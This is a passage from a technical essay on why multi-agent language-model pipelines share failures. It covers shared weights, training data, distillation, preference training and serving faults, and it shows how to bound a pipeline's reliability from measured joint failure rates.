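Some dependence between the two VAT agents remained even with correct handoffs, and part of it could come from what their models have in common. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that are vulnerable to the same inputs. Models may share their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training text, a teacher model, a style of later training, or only the servers they run on. Replacing one model with another removes only some of these links.

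### Identical weights

Two copies of one model that receive the same prompt have the same probability θ of failing on any given task. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the covariance of their failures is the variance of θ across tasks. If p is the model's overall failure rate, then

phi = variance of θ / (p(1 − p))

Phi is 1 if the model either always fails or never fails on each task, and 0 if it is equally likely to fail on every task. Agents with identical weights should therefore share the most failures when the model answers consistently from run to run. The crossed design suggested for the handoff experiment, with models of equal ability, would isolate the effect of sharing weights.

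*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured error correlation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question offered one right and one wrong answer. Runs of Llama 3.1 8B had an error correlation of 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.65 at 0.7 and 0.54 at 1.0, with little change in accuracy. This supports the suspicion that the handoff experiment's low temperature inflated its same-model result. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also lowered their correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without reducing accuracy.

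The researchers also separately ran four models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average correlation (phi) was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. The models were not matched for accuracy, and phi cannot reach 1 when failure rates differ, so the gap may slightly overstate the effect of sharing weights.

### How many independent agents ten copies are worth

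Suppose N agents each make errors with variance σ², and every pair of agents has an error correlation of ρ. Their average error then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of n independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4. In Begin and colleagues' simulated prediction market, where agents bet on the answers, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether 5 or 40 agents took part. An agent answering alone scored 70.2%.

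The correlation of 0.70 comes from markets in which each agent saw the price set by earlier bets, so some of it may come from propagation. Llama's runs outside the market had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to 1.6 independent agents.

For ten agents on ten different models, with the cross-model correlation of 0.40, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent agents. Begin and colleagues report a similar figure, about 2.3, for mixing Llama with Qwen. But with five copies of each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs still share a model. The paper's same-model figures for Llama and Qwen and its cross-model average give a mean correlation of 0.49, so the ten agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. More copies of the two models would add almost nothing.

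N_eff describes the noise in an average, not the probability that both agents in a chain fail, so raising a failure rate to the power of N_eff doesn't give that probability. For example, if ten agents each fail 30% of the time and N_eff is 1.4, the chance that all ten fail is not 0.3^1.4.

### Overlapping pretraining data

In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. If several vendors use the same pages, their models should pick up the same false claims and lack the same facts. Their wrong answers should then match most often on topics that the shared text covers badly. This overlap should exist before later training and persist when the prompt, temperature or server changes.

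A clean test would be to train small models from scratch on collections of text that overlap to different degrees, keeping everything else equal. None of the experiments described so far did this. The correlation of 0.40 between different models on TruthfulQA fits the prediction, but TruthfulQA consists of questions on which popular misconceptions are likely to mislead a model, so the correlation might be lower on other subjects.

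In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a much higher correlation across vendors. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. He suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture as possible reasons, but doesn't test any of these explanations.

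The models may have read about some outcomes during training, which is another possible explanation for the high correlation. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions the average correlation was still 0.78, so they did not produce the high correlation. This check misses questions whose answers leaked to only one or two of the models, but those leaks would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

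Events that surprised everyone are a more serious problem. Spiro defines a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The same outcome therefore enters every model's error. Suppose that half the questions resolve yes, and that two programs ignore the questions and forecast a random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the forecasts a variance of 1/12. The two errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is

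(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two random-number generators would thus show a correlation almost as high as the 0.77 found among the three vendors' models. Real forecasts track outcomes to some extent, so random numbers are not a full baseline, but 0.77 is still very weak evidence of shared weaknesses. Spiro contrasts this figure with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Random numbers would exceed that range too, which suggests that the human figures come from a different kind of task.

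Spiro could run a better test with the Metaculus community forecasts he collected for each question. Comparing the models with those forecasts instead of the outcomes would remove most of the effect of surprising outcomes. If the models still departed from the community in the same direction on the same questions, they would share some influence that the community did not. That influence might only be missing news, because the forecasters could read newspapers while the models saw only a title and a background description.

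The paper's main evidence that models learned their biases from people has the same flaw. Across five subject areas, the average errors of the models and of the community correlated at 0.87 on questions resolved before ChatGPT's release. But both averages use the same outcomes, so a few technology forecasts that unexpectedly failed to come true would make both people and models look too optimistic about technology.

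### A common teacher

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Students of the same teacher should share its peculiar mistakes, even if different vendors trained them from different starting weights, while comparable models trained without that teacher should not. A natural test is to train each of two starting models on each of two teachers, producing four students. If the students' errors depend on the teacher rather than the starting model, distillation is responsible.

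OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a quirk can spread through a vendor's models. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users chose it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, such mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the personality's instructions.

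OpenAI then found many examples of these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It thinks that reusing the models' own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

A wrong belief about tax rates could presumably spread in the same way, and would be harder to notice than mentions of goblins. However, OpenAI traced a habit of wording, not a failure on tasks, and it doesn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reused outputs. Successive models from one vendor also have much else in common, so the case shows a plausible route but doesn't measure how much it contributes to shared failures.

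### Preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for the second step, makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If different companies reward similar answers, their models should make more similar errors after this step than before.

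Begin and colleagues compared published versions of three models from just before and just after DPO. Two of the models are from the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3 family, and the third is from Princeton University.

| | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
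| Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Within each pair, the second model is the first one further trained with DPO, so the comparison supports a causal claim better than a survey of unrelated models would. The Princeton result is the least reliable, because a model with 54.3% accuracy on two-option questions is close to guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu increases of 0.24 and 0.28 don't have this problem.

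But each correlation is between runs of one model, and it can rise without the model becoming more like any other. Suppose that 30% of questions are hard for a model, and that it fails on 80% of its attempts at those and 10% of its attempts at the rest. The correlation between failures in two runs is then 0.48. If DPO makes the model more consistent, so that it fails on 95% of its attempts at the hard questions and 5% at the rest, the correlation rises to 0.78 and accuracy barely changes. The same questions are still hard for it, so a second model whose hard questions are unrelated to those would still fail independently of the first.

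Lowering the temperature has the same effect. Taking Llama from 1.0 to 0.3 raised its correlation by 0.31, more than DPO did in either Tulu model, although Begin and colleagues describe temperature as a contributor and preference training as the primary driver. Supervised fine-tuning may matter almost as much as DPO. The Llama 3.1 8B base model, from which the smaller Tulu 3 was made, had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. (The base model needed a different kind of prompt, so these two figures are not strictly comparable.)

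I think the experiment shows that preference training makes a second copy of the same model less useful. Whether it also makes different vendors' models fail together is still an open question. Researchers could test this by measuring how correlated the failures of two developers' models are before and after preference training. They would need to adjust the temperatures so that each model was equally consistent in both versions.

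### Judging likeness from how models write

Vendors rarely publish enough about their training for an operator to check any of these causes directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) try to infer from models' writing how much the processes that generate it differ. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models, collected 50 responses per prompt from each model, and compared the responses using a file-compression program.

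If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x followed by y. The distance between two texts is

(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Two responses that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. Some of this distance comes only from how often each character appears. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled every response, measured the distances again, and used them to predict the original distances. Their measure of diversity between two models is the part of the original distance that could not be predicted from the scrambled distance, averaged over prompts.

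They then tested whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. They measured these as the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one got wrong, and corrected this share for chance. Suppose two models each fail 30 of 100 questions, fail together on 15 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. At least one is wrong on 45 questions, so the share is 9/45 = 0.20. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on 9% of questions and at least one on 51%. Suppose also that, judging from the other 36 models' errors, two wrong answers match 60% of the time. The share expected by chance is then 0.09/0.51 × 0.6 = 0.106, and the corrected score is (0.20 − 0.106)/(1 − 0.106), or about 0.11. The correction accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, but not for some questions being harder, so the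 score still partly reflects both models failing on the same hard questions.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for semantic distance, which measures how much the meanings of their responses differ. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but significant on only four. The average score for shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among pairs with the least similar.

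With accuracy held fixed, semantic distance correlated more weakly with shared wrong answers (−0.019) than the compression measure did (−0.148). Two models can apparently give similar open-ended answers and still fail on different questions.

Tieman and Markou also call provider labels weak proxies for independence, but they cite the leaderboard studies for this and never include the provider as a competing predictor. We therefore don't know whether compression predicts better than knowing who made the two models. Models from one family may both write alike and fail alike, in which case compression could be picking up a family relationship that an operator already knows about. Adding a same-vendor term, or leaving out same-family pairs, would test this.

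The result also depends on the analysis. Without the scrambling step, greater distance went with slightly *more* shared failure (+0.101), and the researchers cite this reversal as a reason for using the adjusted measure. Controlling for accuracy in its original units instead of ranks shrank the correlation from about −0.14 to −0.026. Testing a new set of models would be fairer than reanalyzing these 38. Even if the rank correlation of −0.216 is correct, it accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank, which is too little for choosing a particular backup.

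The measure also doesn't show why two models are alike, since weights, later training and sampling settings all affect how a model writes. Researchers could learn more from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the 38 models, which started with Meta's weights and was then trained on outputs from a DeepSeek model. Comparing its errors with those of other Llama and DeepSeek models would show which group it resembles more.

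### One fault on several models' servers

Two models whose training has nothing in common can still fail together if they share servers, settings or serving software. Failures with this cause should cluster in time, start and stop when operations change, and not affect copies of the same models running elsewhere.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on the Claude API servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused the models to produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect the same models on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

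An operator running Opus 4.1 upstream and Sonnet 4 downstream on Anthropic's API had both models exposed to the fault during those first days. If the operator had instead tested Opus 4.1 alone on August 26 and Sonnet 4 alone on September 3, using the same tasks, Opus 4.1 would have looked somewhat worse than usual and Sonnet 4 would have looked normal. The combined results would have given no sign of a common cause, because the fault was present during only one of the two tests.

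In an invented example, a fault is present 2% of the time. While it lasts, each of two agents fails on half its tasks, and the rest of the time each fails on 5%. Apart from the effect of this fault, their failures are independent.

| How the operator tests the agents | Each agent's failure rate | Both fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, over many months | 5.9% | 0.75% | 2.5 |
| At separate times, over many months | 5.9% | 0.35% | 1 |
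| Together, on one day without a fault | 5.0% | 0.25% | 1 |

Only the first test finds the association. Testing at separate times gets the failure rates right but misses more than half of the joint failures. Most days have no such fault, so a short experiment will usually miss it even if both agents run side by side, as in the third row. If a fault does occur during a short experiment, it may affect only one condition and be mistaken for an effect of that condition's models. The 18,000-task experiment ran short arms in sequence, so it could have had either problem.

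Anthropic does not say what share of outputs the faulty configuration corrupted, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many joint failures it caused. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The two other faults in the same weeks behaved differently. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of them. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so retrying within a conversation would often have failed again. The other was a compiler bug that could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

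Operators could not have relied on the vendor's notices at the time. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on September 9, while reports about Opus 4.1 were still under investigation. Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later and published the full account on September 17. An operator who had logged the time, model and serving company of every call could have later flagged the affected tasks. Separate scores for each agent, recorded without times, would not have made this possible.

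Shared software above the servers can have a similar effect. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 later did 3% worse on one evaluation in a broader set. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Customers who called the models through the API never received it, so it could have affected one agent and not another even if both used Anthropic's models.

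### Training or operations?

The small positive vendor difference in the handoff experiment and the company effect on HELM could each come from shared training or shared operations. The company effect on the Hugging Face leaderboard is easier to interpret because Hugging Face ran the open models on its own machines. A fault on a vendor's servers therefore can't explain why two of that vendor's models chose the same wrong answers there.

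For open models, an experimenter can separate the effects of shared training from those of shared operations by running each of two models on each of two hosts at the same time. An association due to training will appear whichever hosts the models run on. An association due to operations will appear when the agents share a host, whichever models they run, and will vary over time. Proprietary models offer fewer choices of host, but some are available both from the vendor and through a cloud company. In either case, the experimenter should alternate the agents' tasks over several weeks and mix in a fixed set of easy ones. If both agents start failing the easy tasks in the same hour, the likely cause is a problem with how the models are being served.

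## Bounding a pipeline's reliability from measured joint failures

Tracing joint failures to their causes can take weeks of controlled runs, so an operator may first want to know how often the whole pipeline gets a task right. The co-failure table gives this rate exactly for two agents, but for three or more, even a table for every pair of agents is not enough to determine it.

### Equal pairs, unequal pipelines

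Bhardwaj and colleagues show this with two distributions of success and failure among three agents. In both, each agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and any two succeed together on 46.5%, so every pair has the same co-failure table and the same value on every measure of association.

| Share of tasks | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents succeed | 0.392 | 0.330 |
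| Exactly two succeed | 0.219 | 0.404 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0.185 | 0 |
| None succeeds | 0.204 | 0.265 |

A chain that needs all three agents succeeds 6 percentage points more often under the first distribution. A majority vote does better under the second, where at least two agents are right on 73% of tasks instead of 61%. The pair tables can't be used to distinguish the two distributions because they don't record what the third agent did. When two agents fail together, the third always fails under the second distribution but sometimes succeeds under the first.

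### What separate success rates guarantee

Without any joint data, the worst case for a chain is that the agents never fail on the same task, so that each one spoils different tasks. For m agents with an average success rate of s, this gives

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, 1 − m(1 − s))

This bound extends the lower limit for two agents, and it is zero whenever s is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so the pipeline could fail on every task. The bound is zero at an average success rate of 67% for three agents and 90% for ten. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) derives the same bound for a single model that must recall several items from its prompt.

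The bound is much more useful for reliable agents. Ten agents that each succeed 98% of the time will all succeed together at least 80% of the time, however their failures are related. If their failures were independent, the joint success rate would be 81.7%, so the bound is less than two percentage points lower.

### A three-agent bound by hand

Suppose the VAT chain gains a third agent, which enters each invoice in the accounts. Marking is expensive, so reviewers run the whole chain but mark only two of the three agents on each invoice. They mark three random batches of invoices, one for each pair of agents.

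Out of every 1,000 invoices, the first agent succeeds on 800, the second on 700 and the third on 750. The first and second both succeed on 650, the first and third on 680, and the second and third on 600.

Three agents can succeed or fail in eight patterns. Let r be the number of invoices that all three get right. The other seven counts follow by subtraction. For example, the first agent succeeds alone on 800 − 650 − 680 + r invoices. We add r because the two subtractions each remove the invoices that all three get right.

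| Agents that succeed | Invoices |
|---|---|
| All three | r |
| First and second only | 650 − r |
| First and third only | 680 − r |
| Second and third only | 600 − r |
| First only | r − 530 |
| Second only | r − 550 |
| Third only | r − 530 |
| None | 680 − r |

No count can be negative, so r must be at least 550 (from the "second only" row) and at most 600 (from the "second and third only" row). The chain's reliability is therefore between 55% and 60%. The separate success rates alone would allow anything from 25% to 70%, and their product, 42%, is impossible given the pair data.

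### The linear program

With four or more agents, pair data leave several unknowns instead of one, and the operator needs software. Bhardwaj and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities of the 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure. The program minimises the probability of the pattern in which every agent succeeds, subject to three constraints:

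- No probability is negative.
- The probabilities add up to 1.
- For each group of agents with a measured joint success rate, the patterns in which the whole group succeeds add up to that rate.

Maximising the same probability gives the upper limit. Neither limit can be tightened without more data, because each is the probability given by some distribution that fits all the measured rates.

Structural engineers have used the same technique, and *Bounds on System Reliability by Linear Programming* shows that it works for any system, not only for chains and sets of backups. If the three VAT agents decided by majority vote instead, the operator would find the minimum and maximum combined probability of the patterns with at least two successes, which are 73% and 83%.

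The measured rates are only estimates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each one with a confidence interval and allow the program any values inside the resulting "box" of intervals. With J measured rates and an accepted risk of 5%, they make each interval wide enough to miss its true value at most 5%/J of the time, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most 5%. When none miss, the true distribution satisfies the program's constraints, so the program's minimum cannot exceed the pipeline's true reliability.

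The resulting floor is valid at least 95% of the time if the tasks are drawn independently from one mix. It requires no assumption about how the agents' failures depend on one another. With 1,000 invoices in each batch, the floor for the VAT chain would fall from 55% to about 44%.

### Four agents on 717 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the program on a smaller arm of their experiment, in which four agents running the same model separately attempted 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.28% of the tasks.

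| | Single and pair rates (10) | Triple rates added (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Range if the measured rates were exact | 0.5077 to 0.5565 | 0.5272 to 0.5342 |
| Floor with confidence intervals | 0.2455 | 0.4116 |
| Ceiling with confidence intervals | 0.6087 | 0.5955 |

Exact pair rates would have determined the pipeline's reliability to within five points. Most of the gap between the floors and the observed 0.5328 therefore comes from sampling error, not from uncertainty about how the agents depend on one another.

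Two simpler bounds suggest why the triple rates help so much. Let P₁₂ be the rate at which agents 1 and 2 succeed together, and so on. Then

P(all four succeed) ≥ P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₁₄ − 2P₁

P(all four succeed) ≥ ½(P₁₂₃ + P₁₂₄ + P₁₃₄ − P₁)

With 717 tasks, each interval extends about 5 points on either side of its rate. In the worst case, these errors total 25 points in the first bound, where P₁ counts twice, and 10 in the second. The actual floors were 26 and 12 points below the corresponding exact limits. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve these gaps.

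This was only a demonstration of the program. The researchers didn't need it because they had marked all four agents on every task and could count the 382 tasks on which all four succeeded. That count gives a 95% lower limit of about 0.50, much better than 0.41. The arrangement also required only three of the four agents to succeed, so the chance that all four do is not its reliability.

### A fitted model that more data makes worse

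Analysts often avoid such wide ranges by assuming a particular form of dependence. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which extends Karl Pearson's hidden normal variables to any number of agents. Each agent gets a hidden score on each task:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × the agent's own noise

The factor and the noise both follow the standard normal distribution, and the agent succeeds if its score exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold from the agent's success rate and ρ from the pair rates, then uses the model to compute the probability that all agents succeed. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this kind of model to analyse majority votes among language models.

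The first of the two distributions above came from this model, with ρ = 0.64. If the agents follow the second, the model still fits every success rate and every pair rate exactly, but it estimates the chain's reliability at 39.2% instead of the true 33.0%. A 95% lower limit would be about 5 points below the estimate with 250 tasks, and about 2 points below with 2,000. The error stays at 6.2 points as tasks are added, so the lower limit ends up above the true reliability almost every time.

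Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this must eventually happen whenever a fitted model overestimates reliability in this way. They also simulated it by drawing data from each distribution 200 times at each sample size and recording how often the lower limit was at or below the true reliability. The first distribution is a control, because the model is correct there.

| Tasks | Model wrong (second distribution) | Model correct (first distribution) | Linear program, both |
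|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The model's lower limit works as intended in the control, where the model is correct, so the collapse comes from the wrong assumption about dependence. An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse using data from the Gaussian model itself, where the theorem does not apply. The current version discloses and corrects this error.

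The second distribution is the worst case that fits the pair rates. An analyst who had marked all three agents on the same 250 tasks would quickly see that the model didn't fit, since it predicts about 46 tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds and there would be none. But that analyst could count the joint successes directly and wouldn't need the model.

Real answers show a similar error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, finds that every model tested got the same 5.2% of MATH-500's mathematics problems wrong. A one-factor statistical model calibrated to the correlations between pairs underestimated this share by a factor of about 2.5. Someone relying on that estimate would overestimate how often at least one model in a large set of backups would answer correctly.

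### Three readers for one hazard page

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (November 2026) instead puts an assumed amount of dependence into a reliability model and checks how much the result changes. The pipeline it studies looks up a chemical in the European Chemicals Agency's records. One agent finds the page, another captures it as images, and a third reads off the official hazard statements.

The researchers replaced the third agent with three agents, each running a different model: GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Ordinary code kept each hazard statement that a majority of the three reported. Each model read the pages of nine substances ten times, and an answer counted as correct only if its whole list of hazard statements matched the agency's.

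The reliability model uses a method from industrial safety engineering. It treats a fraction γ of the strongest agent's failure rate as the rate of shared-cause failures, in which all three agents fail at once, and treats each agent's remaining failures as independent. The vote fails if at least two agents fail or if the voting code fails. The researchers assume the code fails once in 1,000 tasks.

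These are the estimated failure rates, assuming that 80% of substances have more than one hazard statement:

| | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three agents with γ = 0 | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote did much better than the two weaker agents but showed no advantage over the best one, GPT-5-mini, which made no errors in 90 runs while the vote made one. The vote's error occurred when a call to Gemini failed, so the two remaining agents had to agree, and Qwen omitted a statement. If the voting code failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would have little advantage even over Gemini alone.

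Changing γ from 0 to 1 has little effect in these calculations. With perfect voting code, it raises the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. This is not good evidence that dependence is harmless, because shared failures in this model cannot exceed the strongest agent's failure rate. That agent never failed in the test, so the model could include almost no shared failures.

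The model also leaves out the dependence between the two weaker agents, which matters most here because they can outvote GPT-5-mini when they fail together. On substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed on 10% of runs and Qwen on 43%. If these failures were independent, both agents would fail on about 4% of runs, but their separate rates are consistent with anything from 0 to 10%. They never failed together in the test, but this could easily be chance, because Gemini's failures all came from one substance and Qwen's from three.

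The researchers used saved copies of the correct pages, so the first two agents contributed no errors. As they point out, extra copies of the last agent cannot correct a mistake that all of them receive. If the first agent opened the wrong page for 5% of substances, all three readers would get that page, and the vote would fail on nearly all of those substances.

The ranges in the table also understate the uncertainty. They show how much the estimates depend on prior assumptions, and they are calculated as if ten readings of one page were ten separate tests. When the researchers counted substances instead, the range was 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 5% to 41% for the vote, so the study can't show whether the vote is better or worse than the best agent.

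Larger comparisons also give little reason to expect a vote to beat the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four panels of three models on clinical questions. The panels performed like their middling members, and sometimes all three models in a panel gave the same wrong answer.

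### When to use a bound and when to test the pipeline

The linear program doubles in size with each additional agent. Ten agents have 1,024 patterns, which is a manageable number, but fifty have more than a thousand trillion. An operator could bound smaller blocks of agents separately and combine the results, though the combined bound would be looser. For example, if two blocks are each at least 90% reliable, the guarantee for both together is only 80%. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this approach but have not measured how much looser the bound becomes.

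A floor also applies only to the models, the arrangement of agents and the mix of tasks that produced the data. Suppose a pipeline succeeds on 95% of simple invoices and 55% of hard ones. If a fifth of the test invoices are hard, it succeeds on 87% of the whole test set. If half of next month's invoices are hard, it will succeed on 75%, although no agent has changed. Recording results separately for each kind of task lets the operator recalculate the floor for a new mix. The operator can't do this after a model update, because the agents need new tests.

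The measurements must also come from the running chain, not from separate tests on clean inputs. The program is most useful when marking every agent on every task would cost too much, as in the VAT example.

An operator who can run the whole pipeline and check its final answers does not need to derive a reliability bound from its parts. The count of correct final answers reflects any dependence between the agents, so a binomial confidence interval computed from that count gives the lower limit. For example, 300 independent tasks without a failure support a claim of at least 99% reliability, with 95% confidence.

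That calculation requires fixing the number of tasks in advance, but many teams watch the running results and stop when they look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that remains valid when teams do this. To show that a pipeline succeeds more than 80% of the time, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. The operator can make the claim once the score reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a longer run with some failures. If the chance of success never exceeds 80% on any task, whatever happened on the earlier ones, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In 8,000 simulated runs of 500 tasks with a true success rate of exactly 80%, the score reached 20 in 4.7% of runs.
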